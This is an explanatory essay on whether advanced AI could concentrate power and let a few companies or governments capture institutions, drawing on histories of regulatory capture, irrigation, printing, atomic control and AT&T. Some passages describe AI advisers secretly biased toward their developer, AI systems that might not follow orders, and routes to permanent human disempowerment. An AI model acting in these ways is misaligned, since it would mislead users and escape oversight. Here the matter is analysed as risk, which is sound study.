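# Does AI Concentrate Problem-Solving Power, and What Keeps a Technology from Becoming a Tool of Control?

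## What capture means and how the argument runs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or research. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about how it will affect the distribution of power. Some argue that advanced AI will concentrate a society's problem-solving power, meaning the capacity to find and carry out solutions, in a few companies or governments, and that whoever holds this power can then make other institutions serve their own ends. Others answer that knowledge spreads, that rivals check one another, and that a society that remembers what went well and badly can resist. The dispute is about capture, which means gaining so much influence over an institution or technology that it serves the captor instead of the people it exists to serve.

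### Regulatory capture and state capture

Economists first worked out the idea of capture for regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the limits on truck size and weight that every U.S. state had by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul traffic from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railroad, a difference that road wear can hardly explain.

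Stigler then compared weight limits across the states. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railroads less) and where the highways were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Much of the variation therefore had other causes, and the comparison matches rules to interests without tracing how the railroads obtained the limits they wanted. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket treats his "as a rule" as an overclaim.

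Stigler's account of what captors want has held up better than the rule. A politically strong industry usually seeks power over its rivals rather than cash, because newcomers can enter and claim a share of a subsidy. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners sought import quotas that cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners.

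State capture extends the idea of capture from one regulator to a whole country's rules. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, in *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000), studied the formerly communist countries of Europe and Central Asia, where some firms were paying officials and politicians to shape the law. They distinguished this from administrative corruption, in which a firm bribes an official to bend a rule without changing it, and from influence, in which a firm shapes the rule without paying anyone. Hellman and Kaufmann, in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* (2001), give bribes for parliamentary votes, favourable decrees and court decisions as classic examples of state capture.

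To measure state capture, the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries in 1999. *Capture al Estado, capture al día*, the Spanish version of Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's paper (2001), reports that 43% of firms in Moldova said the sale of parliamentary votes to private interests had significantly affected their business, against 8% in Slovenia. These figures are based on managers' reports, not records of bribes. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's later statement to a South African judicial inquiry, reports that in high-capture countries the firms that bought rules grew more than twice as fast as other firms, while firms as a whole grew at somewhat less than half the rate of those in low-capture countries. It adds that capture can be legal, since an elite that controls lawmaking also decides what the law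 forbids.

Capture through AI doesn't require a bribe either. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes AI advisers that favour the company that built them, because the company trained them to or because nobody checked whether the training had biased them that way. A user who relies on such an adviser depends on a captured technology, and a ministry that relies on it may become captured itself.

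### Concentration, lock-in and two senses of power

Concentration is the share of a capability, resource or decision that the few largest holders have. It makes capture easier but is not itself capture, and the 1999 survey shows how far apart the two can lie. Belarus and Uzbekistan scored about as low on state capture as Hungary and Slovenia. Hellman and colleagues suggest that private business there was too small, and the regimes too authoritarian, for firms to capture much of anything. Power was highly concentrated, in the state. Nor were the captors mainly the biggest firms with the best connections. Large state-owned companies tended to have influence already, while newer private firms with weaker ties to officials more often paid for it. (The sample leaned towards small and medium firms and caught few of the famous oligarchs, so it understates what the largest private groups did.)

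Lock-in is a further condition in which people can no longer change the arrangement of power or values they live under. An election, a court ruling or a new rival may still free a captured agency, but lock-in begins when such remedies are no longer available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the most extreme form, permanent human disempowerment, as humanity losing both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it. People might survive that, and even prosper. Lock-in could also occur on a smaller scale, within a single country.

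Arguments about AI easily confuse two senses of "power". Power to do things is the ability to produce a result, such as a new drug or a working bridge, while power over people is the ability to make them act against their own wishes. AI directly increases the first. A company whose system designs better drugs than anyone else's can do more than before, but it gains power over hospitals only if they cannot buy elsewhere, do without the drugs, or get a government to step in. Any argument that AI leads to capture has to explain how power to do things becomes power over people.

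### Models, compute and weights

Most general AI systems in use today are built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model rather than by hand. Computers run the model on many examples, score its output and adjust the weights slightly, over and over. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. It is a fair guide to cost, because calculation on that scale needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Running the finished model also takes compute, and the cost grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each problem.

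A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, so a model can lose the label when more capable ones appear.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to its servers, so it can refuse a customer, change the model or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained weights. Others can then run and alter the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. But open weights do not settle who has control, because the developer may withhold the training data or the method, and anyone who wants to run a large model for many users still needs the chips. Control over AI therefore has several parts (who can train a model, run it, change it or cut others off), and different actors may hold different parts.

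### The argument in five steps

Writers who expect AI to end in capture differ in detail, but the core of their case runs as follows.

1. AI does a growing share of a society's problem-solving.
2. A few actors control the best AI.
3. Those actors come to need other people less.
4. The checks on them weaken.
5. The result becomes hard to reverse.

80,000 Hours supplies most of the reasoning for each step and lists ways it could fail. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every link in a risk argument of this general kind needs its own evidence. A striking test result for a new model bears on step 1 but provides very little evidence about step 4.

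**AI does more of the problem-solving.** The reason to expect this is that AI could take over many kinds of labour at once, whereas earlier machines took over particular kinds. The timing is much less clear. In a survey of leading AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it would automate all human occupations only by 2116, even though the two questions sound alike. It would count against this step if AI hit a ceiling in work that matters, such as research or persuasion, or if the time people saved with AI went back into checking and repairing its output. Usage figures alone can't show whether AI is doing more of the problem-solving, because a person can consult a model all day and still solve the problems themselves.

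**Few actors control the best AI.** Only a few organisations can pay for the largest training runs, and developers keep some models for their own use. A more contested reason is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, the improved AI speeds it up further, and the first developer to start the loop pulls ahead of the rest. This step would look weak if laggards kept catching up within months or open-weight models stayed close behind closed ones. 80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that progress will come to depend less on expensive training and more on the compute used while a model is running, which could let more companies reach the frontier. Counting companies is not enough to test any of this, because ten developers that rent their chips from one supplier are less independent than they look.

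**They need other people less.** Large undertakings have so far required large workforces, so their leaders have had to convince workers that the project is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Governments also depend on people, because healthy and contented citizens work more productively, pay more tax and rebel less. An actor with enough capable AI could do without much of this cooperation. This step of the argument would be weaker if wages held their share of national income while AI spread, if governments still drew their revenue mainly from people's earnings, or if staff could still halt a project by refusing to work on it. It would also be weaker if AI were unreliable, because a leader who suspects that the systems might not follow orders has good reason to keep people around.

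This third step does not strictly depend on the second. If hundreds of firms owned excellent AI, none would dominate the others, but workers could still lose their bargaining power against all the firms together.

**The checks weaken.** At this step, power to do things has to become power over people. 80,000 Hours describes three ways this could happen. An actor might use AI to seize an existing institution, to grow rich enough to sway or bypass it, or to interfere with the public's ability to understand events and organise. The experts it consulted disagreed about which route matters most. Each could also make the others easier, since wealth buys political influence, and control of a government makes it easier to gather wealth and manage information.

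None of this follows automatically from the third step. Officials may obey a court out of law, habit or conviction long after the state has stopped needing its taxpayers. 80,000 Hours replies that today's checks developed in a world that ran on human labour and in which capabilities were far more even. But it also concedes that people who have power now, including voters and the media in democracies, will fight hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on. A rule that no powerful actor has yet wanted to break is weak evidence that checks will hold. Better evidence would be a check that held against real opposition, such as a merger that a regulator blocked although the leading AI company wanted it, or a court order that a government carried out against its own interest.

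**The result is hard to reverse.** If machines do the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings lose their force. AI systems could go on applying a dictator's values after the dictator dies, and a regime without foreign rivals would face no outside pressure. Sienicki and Sienicki object that handing decisions to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the whole arrangement. Nobody can observe permanence directly, so the useful evidence is whether organisations that have delegated important work to AI take it back or change supplier at tolerable cost. If they regularly did, that would count against this step. A formal right to withdraw would not count against it if nobody in the organisation remembered how to do the work.

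### The rival claim about shared memory

One reply is to accept much of the first three steps but dispute the fourth. The rival claim is that a society with shared memory can recognise capture while it is under way and stop it. Shared memory is common knowledge of past outcomes, good and bad, and of what caused them, which means that everyone knows these things, knows that others know them, and so on. Members of such a society would recognise capture because they know where similar arrangements led before, and they could act together to stop it because each would expect the others to act too.

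Defenders of this claim would have to show that people identify capture early enough to matter and can tell it from ordinary success. A company may hold a large share of a market because its product is better, so memory would be of little use if it led people to suspect capture at every large company.

For the rival claim to hold, people must also be able to act easily on what they know, and Stigler gives a reason to doubt that they can. He thought a direct and informed vote would have thrown out the oil import quotas. But a democracy cannot poll everyone on every measure, so voters give wide discretion to representatives, whom an organised industry can influence.

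The record must also stay outside the captor's control. 80,000 Hours says it could be undermined by secrecy about what AI systems can do, change too fast for people to follow, biased AI advisers and deliberate campaigns of persuasion. It regards this as the least studied of its three routes and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration on its own. Timing also matters, because if the third step has already happened, a well-informed public may see exactly what is going on but have little left to withhold.

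Finally, defenders would need to separate the effect of memory from the effects of what tends to accompany it. Hellman and Kaufmann found that, at any given pace of economic reform, state capture was far lower in the post-communist countries with stronger civil liberties. This could be because a free press and free associations kept a public record and spread it, but the finding is equally consistent with courts and competitive elections limiting capture, or with captors cutting back the liberties themselves. A proper test would compare societies with similar institutions whose members differ in what they commonly know about their own past.

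## Why some older technologies centralised control and others did not, to 1946

Writers who expect AI to end in capture assume that a technology can centralise control. Some earlier technologies seem to have done so and others did not. Tax-collecting rulers appeared where people grew grain, while thousands of separate owners ran the printing presses of Renaissance Europe. Two essays still shape the debate about why. The historian Lewis Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, argued that large technical systems have served central rule since the first kingdoms. The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, asked how much of this centralisation comes from the hardware and how much from the people who choose and arrange it.

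### Mumford's two kinds of technology

Mumford used the term "democratic technics" for small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal energy, and that the craftsman or farmer directs even when it involves machines. It had limited reach, but it was widespread and made few demands, so it could adapt and recover. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings combined writing, mathematics and irrigation with forced labour. Its most important machines were made up of people, whom rulers organised as replaceable parts of a work gang, an army or a bureaucracy.

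On Mumford's account, ancient rulers could extend this system only so far. Farming took up about 90% of the population's labour, and villages resisted absorption, so even the Roman Empire left them considerable autonomy once it had collected its taxes. The system could also collapse if one link in the chain of command was missing, and the people in it had their own purposes and sometimes disobeyed. In 1964, Mumford believed that automation had removed this dependence on people who might disobey, which is also the third step of the argument about AI. He thought most people would accept the modern system because it gives them a share of its goods, on condition that they take what it offers and ask for nothing else.

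Mumford traced the danger to human compulsions older than the wheel rather than to any particular invention, and he called his account a warning, not a prediction. The essay therefore offers examples but no way to tell in advance whether a new technology will be authoritarian, though a historian can always call it that after seeing who ended up in control of it.

### What a technology requires and what its owners arrange

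Winner made the question more precise by separating two claims. One is that people can arrange a flexible technology to favour some groups over others. The other is that certain technologies leave no such choice, because adopting them means adopting a particular form of authority.

His best example of deliberate arrangement comes from the historian Robert Ozanne. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The skilled moulders there had organised a union, and unskilled workers could run the new machines. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years. By then it had destroyed the union. McCormick accepted less efficient production so that he would no longer depend on workers who could refuse to work.

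A technology can centralise control without anyone intending it to. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner reports that two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. However, his figures only compare the number of growers before and after the harvester was introduced. Without a similar crop that stayed unmechanised, we can't tell how much of the decline the harvester caused.

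Winner thought that in cases like these, people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because they can still refuse it or change its design. Later, investment and habit fix the early choices in place.

Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships would need strict authority even after a revolution, because somebody has to coordinate the work. Winner calls this a claim of practical necessity, meaning that the technology won't run unless certain social conditions hold. A weaker claim is only that a technology is strongly compatible with some political arrangement. Supporters of solar power, for instance, said that it suited local self-government, not that it required it.

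Winner also asked whether the authority a technology requires stays inside the technical system or reaches the society around it. A ship at sea may need a captain, but it doesn't follow that the country needs one. He doubted that people separate the two kinds of authority so easily, and cited a study of American business leaders who saw the authority structure of the firm as a model for government.

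Railways show how hard it is to tell whether a technology requires central management or merely suits it. The business historian Alfred Chandler documented that small family firms mostly could not run railways, and that railways created the first administrative hierarchies in American business. Winner accepted that large technical systems tend to be highly compatible with central management. He left open whether they require it, since people had pointed to Swedish car assembly teams and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as signs that other arrangements could work.

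### The dispute over the Long Island bridges

Winner's most famous and most contested example is the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who built roads and parks in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, put up some two hundred of them. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for buses, which were twelve feet tall. Following Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had built them low on purpose to keep poor and Black people, who normally travelled by bus, away from places such as Jones Beach, his public park.

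Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced this account to two interviews that Caro had conducted decades later, with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and Lee Koppelman, a planner. Koppelman had measured some of the bridges and could confirm their height, but he had only inferred the motive. Joerges also disputed the effect, because people without cars could take the railway, which had served Long Island since 1877, or use the ordinary roads that ran alongside and across the parkways. Parkways across the United States barred buses and trucks anyway. The one exception Joerges knew of was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, which bus operators won the right to use after a long fight.

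Later measurements give some support to the claim about intent. In *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, the planning historian Thomas Campanella (2017) compared the clearances of the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 bridges on other parkways of the time. Moses's were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average on the eastbound side as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. The other parkways also banned buses, so the ban can't explain why his bridges were lower. But the measurements don't show that the bridges kept anyone from the beach who would otherwise have gone. Moses wrote in 1951 that the 80-cent one-way fare was sending low-income families to Coney Island instead.

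Joerges concluded that the power people see in a building usually lies in the rights to use it and to exclude others. This is a useful correction, but it overlooks how hard structures are to change. A later official could have lifted a ban on buses with a signature, whereas raising two hundred bridges would have been very expensive. Even if the ban alone kept buses out, the low bridges made that exclusion harder to reverse.

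### Crops that rulers could tax

Neither essay is enough to predict where control will end up. Economists and political scientists have since used historical data to study individual technologies, and four conditions recur: whether somebody can seize what the technology produces, whether rivals can enter, how many people the technology needs, and whether jurisdictions compete.

Research on early farming gives the clearest support for the idea that seizure matters. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) argue that the rise of states depended less on how much food people grew than on whether others could take it. In the conventional account, farming made land more productive, and the surplus fed an elite who built states. According to SciTechDaily's summary of the research, grain is easy to tax because farmers have to harvest cereals and store them in accessible places.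 Root crops can stay in the ground and keep less well once farmers dig them up.

Mayshar and colleagues tested the two explanations by comparing the effect of growing cereals with the effect of having productive land, using several data sets that together span several millennia. They report that cereals caused more hierarchy and that land productivity had no similar effect. In an earlier summary, *Cereals, appropriability, and hierarchy* (2015), Mayshar, Moav and colleagues add that hierarchy developed only where cereals out-yielded roots and tubers by enough. That condition makes sense because a farmer who could live equally well on either has good reason to plant roots and tubers, which a tax collector can't carry off.

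The yield gap between cereals and roots also helps establish whether growing grain led to hierarchy or rulers made their subjects grow grain, because the gap depends on soil and climate, which rulers did not choose. But regions that suit cereals also differ from regions that suit roots in other ways, such as disease and contact with neighbours, and the causal claim holds only if the analysis separates out these differences. The finding also concerns only the rise of hierarchy, and a state that taxes grain might defend its farmers well or treat them very badly.

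### Water and autocracy

Irrigation is an older test case. Karl Wittfogel's *Oriental Despotism* linked large waterworks to autocracy. ISET's *Link Between Irrigation and Autocracy* (2015) gives the usual reasoning, which is that such systems need strong leadership to direct their building and upkeep. In Winner's terms, this is a claim that the technology requires central authority.

Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017), in *Irrigation and Autocracy*, found that countries whose agriculture depended on irrigation score about six points lower on democracy today than countries with rain-fed agriculture. They used the 21-point polity2 scale, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic governments to +10 for the most democratic. The pattern was qualitatively similar among regions within countries, so national differences such as colonial history are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

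As with cereals, autocracy might have led to irrigation rather than the reverse, because autocrats can order people to dig canals. In a 2012 version of their study, Bentzen and colleagues therefore used geography, which no ruler could change, to estimate how much irrigation could raise yields in each place, instead of looking at actual canals. This deals with reverse causation, but a dry climate could still affect politics in other ways, such as by influencing where people settle or which lands attract conquerors.

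*Irrigation and Autocracy* also proposes a different mechanism from Wittfogel's. It argues that irrigation in dry areas let landed elites monopolise water and the land it could reach, which made them strong enough to oppose democracy. Dependence on irrigation does go with more unequal landholding, both across modern countries and in premodern societies that ethnographers surveyed. This part of the evidence is correlational, but it fits the monopoly explanation better than Wittfogel's, since a need for coordination would produce powerful managers but not necessarily large landowners. If the monopoly explanation is right, irrigation's political effects depended on who owned the water and the land it could reach, and irrigation did not in itself require autocracy.

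### Printers and their rivals

A printing press is much harder to monopolise than a river. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz in the mid-fifteenth century, and by 1600 more than 7,000 firms had printed books in over 300 European cities. Dittmar and Seabold, in *New media and competition*, collected data on what printers in these cities published between 1454 and 1600 and how much competition they faced. Competition among printers predicted how much business education and Protestant content a city got. Cities whose printers published more business education grew more, and cities with more Protestant printing saw more institutional change during the Reformation.

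These are only correlations. A rich trading city might attract many printers, buy many books on business, and grow for reasons unconnected with either. So Dittmar and Seabold also used the deaths of printers, because the timing of a death has little to do with a city's prospects. A related study, *New media, competition and growth*, found that when the owner-manager of a printing firm died prematurely, the firm's output fell sharply, but new printers entered the city's market. Competition and the city's total output stayed higher afterwards. Established printers had apparently been keeping others out, even in a trade this open.

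Dittmar and Seabold report that the deaths confirm the links between competition, content and outcomes. This is stronger evidence than the simple comparison of cities, but each death also removed a man with his own beliefs and customers, which might have changed the city's books even if competition had no effect.

Europe's political division probably also helped, because a printer banned from one city could set up in another. The two studies can't measure this effect because all their cities were in Europe, which had many rival governments. A proper comparison would need a region where one ruler controlled every press. The question of who could enter the market, and under whose law, came up again with telephone networks and the internet.

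### Railways and the size of armies

Mumford thought that rulers had gained from needing fewer people, but for a century or more railways made them need more. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied the size of armies in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that railways let nineteenth-century states field and supply mass armies, and that forces grew significantly as a result. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made such armies less desirable.

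Onorato and colleagues found little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in levels of mobilisation. This counts against the main rival explanation, which is political. Many historians date the mass army from the 1790s, when the French revolutionaries conscripted citizens on a huge scale. If those historians were right, the share of people under arms should have jumped around that time and stayed high.

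This evidence is weaker than the research on crops or printing, because it rests mainly on timing. Railways spread along with factories, growing populations and better-organised governments, any of which could have enlarged armies. The thirteen powers armed against one another, so they aren't thirteen independent tests. The researchers also interpolated population figures for missing years, and they warn that their numbers for China may overstate its forces.

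The railway case separates two things that Mumford treated as one. Railways centralised decisions, because someone had to plan timetables and supply for a whole army, and they also raised the number of people a government had to mobilise. However, a government that needs people doesn't necessarily have to bargain with them. The forced labour in Mumford's own examples required enormous numbers of workers, who had very little say. McCormick's moulders were far fewer, but they had power over him because they were hard to replace and could stop work together. The size of an army therefore doesn't show what its soldiers could demand in return.

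### Atomic energy in 1946

The atom bomb is Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires central authority. He argued that as long as bombs exist, their destructive power makes a strict, closed chain of command necessary, whatever the political system. This doesn't settle whether one government, several, or a body that belongs to all of them should control it. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, its officials tried to design a body that would belong to all governments.

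In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee expected the United Nations to set up a commission on atomic energy, as Acheson (1946) explained in the letter accompanying the final report. Most of the work fell to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the scientific work on the bomb, and Chester Barnard, a senior business executive. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

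The consultants first considered letting each country run its own atomic industry under international inspection, but judged this unlikely to succeed. A government could use much the same mines and plants for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors would have to detect small diversions of material and guess at intentions. The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The Authority would control the supply from the mine onwards and release small amounts to countries for peaceful use. This would make inspection easier, because any mine or processing plant outside the Authority would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. Some recent proposals for international control of AI draw on this plan.

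Unlike knowledge, uranium suited such a scheme because an authority could find, count and hold it, as tax collectors could with grain. Oppenheimer and the other consultants described the American monopoly as resting partly on knowledge, from pure theory to practical know-how. Some of that know-how was tacit, meaning engineers used it but could not easily write it down, which slowed its spread. Passing any of the knowledge to another country could still speed up a rival bomb programme. Yet international control required the United States to share a good deal of it, because other governments could hardly judge a plan for an industry they did not understand.

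The order of events was therefore a serious difficulty, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* covers the transition in its final section. The United States would hand over information and facilities in stages and would not have to stop making bombs at the outset, while other countries would have to open their territory to the Authority. Each side had reason to fear that the other would stop halfway.

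President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it first. He kept the international authority but added swift punishment for countries that broke the rules, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control and punishment was working. On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out the controls. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed a report along American lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go into force without Soviet agreement.

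The plan might well have failed even without Baruch's veto clause, although nobody can test that. The clause gave the Soviet government a clear ground for refusal, and it threatened a country that expected to lose most votes in the United Nations. But the consultants' version, which lacked the clause, already had the problem of who had to act first. It would also have let an international body own mines and plants on Soviet soil while the United States still had bombs. And the Soviet Union was by then working on a bomb of its own. Rivalry between governments, which had probably made it harder to silence printers, kept atomic energy from having a single owner. It also gave each government that could afford a bomb a reason to build one and to set up the closed chain of command that came with it.

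## Telephone networks, the internet and AI surveillance, 1956–2023

Unlike a printer in Renaissance Europe, a new telephone maker needs a network to connect its products to. In mid-twentieth-century America, American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) controlled 98% of long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its local companies bought their equipment from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which relied on inventions from AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories. Together these companies made up the Bell System.

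In January 1949 the U.S. government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms. The government accused Bell of shutting rivals out of the equipment market by using exclusive contracts and refusing to license patents.

### What the 1956 decree opened

The suit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its 7,820 existing patents, about 1.3% of all unexpired U.S. patents, free of charge to almost anyone who applied. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

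Bell had considerable influence on these terms. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) recount in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that the Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against breaking up the company. The attorney general invited Bell to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in 1954 Bell proposed compulsory licensing. The final decree was harsher than this offer, because Bell had wanted to keep charging reasonable royalties. Even so, a congressional committee concluded in 1959 that the decree had left the equipment monopoly in place.

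The decree still had a large effect, mostly in industries that the lawsuit was not about. Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In their 2017 working paper, they counted citations by other companies, because a patent has to cite any earlier patent it builds on, even one that is free to use. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, the Bell patents received about 17% more citations than they would otherwise have had.

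The gain was small in absolute terms, about 0.02 extra citations per patent each year above an expected 0.115. An earlier draft, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, estimated the increase at 7%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Citations by young, small firms and individual inventors rose by 32%, against about 6% for everyone else. Bell had preferred to trade its patents for other companies' patents, and small inventors had few to offer. General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America already had an exchange agreement with Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new. Their citations did not rise, as they should have if Bell's technologies had simply become more popular.

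Free access to Bell's patents had almost no effect in the market for telephone equipment. Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so rivals could copy the technology but had nobody to sell it to. This is a problem for the view that power disperses as knowledge spreads, because the knowledge that spread after 1956 helped newcomers only where Bell did not control the customers.

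However, the study can't fully separate the effects of the decree's two main terms. A firm making measuring instruments got free licences to Bell's patents and a guarantee that Bell would not enter its market. Watzinger and colleagues credit the licences because Bell had not been active in such industries before, but the guarantee may also have encouraged some inventors.

### The break-up of 1984

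Newcomers tried for decades to connect their equipment and services to AT&T's network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated the industry, at first sided with AT&T. *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?* (Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, 2011) lists three cases, decided between 1955 and 1978, in which appeal courts overturned the FCC's rulings. The FCC might have protected the monopoly for much longer if companies had been unable to appeal to an independent court.

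The government sued again in 1974 on much the same grounds as in 1949. The Department of Defense objected again, but this time the Justice Department persisted. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms. A household in Chicago still had only one local company to choose from, but the break-up brought competition in the things that connect to a local network, such as long-distance service, telephones and data processing.

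*When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (ProMarket, 2023) compares patenting in the fields affected by AT&T's break-up with patenting in similar fields. It reports that the two groups followed the same trend until 1982. After the break-up was announced, patenting in the affected fields grew by 19% more, or about 1,000 extra patents a year. Inventors also tried a wider range of technical approaches, and Bell Labs produced as many important patents as before. Computing was changing quickly in those years, and the estimate assumes that both groups of fields benefited from it to a similar degree.

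### Open protocols and the growth of platforms

The internet's designers made their network open from the start, whereas courts and prosecutors had to force the telephone network open. The designers used protocols, which are published rules for exchanging data. A computer breaks a message into packets and labels each one with a destination address. Each network along the way can pass the packets on towards that address without inspecting their contents. Any network that follows the rules can join by connecting to one already on the internet, and any program that can send and receive packets will work across all of them. Tim Berners-Lee could therefore add the World Wide Web around 1990 without asking network operators to change anything. Some functions, such as allocating addresses, remained centralized, and users still needed a company to connect them.

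The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls the internet and the personal computer "generative" because people can build on them without permission from a company or a government. The American Prospect's *The Manichean World of Tim Wu* (2011) summarises his worry that this freedom also lets in viruses and other mischief. Users then turn to safer devices that their sellers still control, such as the iPhone.

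Security is only one reason control became concentrated again. Open protocols let anyone start a service but did not require services to connect with one another. Much online activity moved to platforms, which are services that connect users with each other or with sellers, and several forces favour the largest platforms.

The first is the network effect, where a service becomes more useful to each user as others join. Someone who leaves a social network for a better one loses touch with friends who stay behind. This depends on how the service is designed, since people can change email providers and still write to the same friends.

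Data can have a similar effect. A search engine with many users can improve its rankings by recording which results they click on, and better rankings help attract more users. A new rival has no such records. The size of this advantage is less clear, because a company probably learns much less from its billionth click than from its millionth.

Most people keep the search engine or browser that came with their device, so whoever controls the device can sell the default position. Google has long paid Apple to be the default search engine on the iPhone. Users can switch, but a rival with an equally good product still starts at a large disadvantage.

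This growth becomes capture only when the owner can use the service against the people who rely on it, for instance by hiding a competitor's products, and those people can't realistically leave.

### Tim Wu's cycle

In *The Master Switch* (2010), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued that communications industries repeatedly go from open to closed, a pattern he called the Cycle. A new technology arrives amid high hopes, and amateurs and small firms experiment with it. Consumers grow tired of poor quality, and established companies fear for their revenue. A powerful businessman, often with the government's help, then takes control and makes the industry run smoothly. The industry stays closed until a newer technology or government intervention opens it again. Wu found this pattern in telephony, broadcasting, film and computing, and feared that the internet would follow.

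Decherney and colleagues tested the claim against the history of the telephone. Bell's first patents expired in 1894, and by 1907 independent companies had 3.1 million telephones to Bell's 3.0 million. Bell later regained its monopoly, as the Cycle predicts. Wu attributed this mainly to AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, and the financial power of J. P. Morgan. But after the Kingsbury Commitment, a 1913 agreement with the government, Bell bought far fewer independent telephone lines, and independents still had 45% of all lines.

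The purchases picked up again only in 1917. By then the market was nearly saturated, and many independents preferred to sell rather than compete for Bell's customers. In August 1918 the federal government took over the telephone system for a year. The postmaster general, Albert Burleson, wanted a single national system, told companies to continue their mergers, and approved 34 consolidations of competing systems. Rivals and the government did as much as Vail to close the industry, so a policy aimed only at ambitious businessmen would have missed much of the cause.

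Mobile phones are a more direct counterexample. Fortune's *The Puzzling Pessimism of Tim Wu* (2010) reports that in about 2006, American phone companies had total control over handsets and let customers install almost no software. They began to lose this control in 2007, when Apple had enough bargaining power to set terms for selling the iPhone through AT&T.

Mobile telephony became more open without a break-up or a court order, because a newcomer from another industry had a product that a phone company wanted.

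But The American Prospect also uses the iPhone as an example of a device that closes the internet. Both descriptions are fair, because Apple took power over software away from the phone companies and kept much of it, which made the phone more open than earlier handsets and more closed than a personal computer. Decherney and colleagues make a similar point about telephony, where "openness" meant competing local networks in 1907 but access to a single local network in 1984. The Cycle also has no fixed length, so a defender can always say that an open industry has yet to close. It describes real pressures, but we can't use it to predict when a particular industry will close or who will control it.

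### Facial recognition and protest in China

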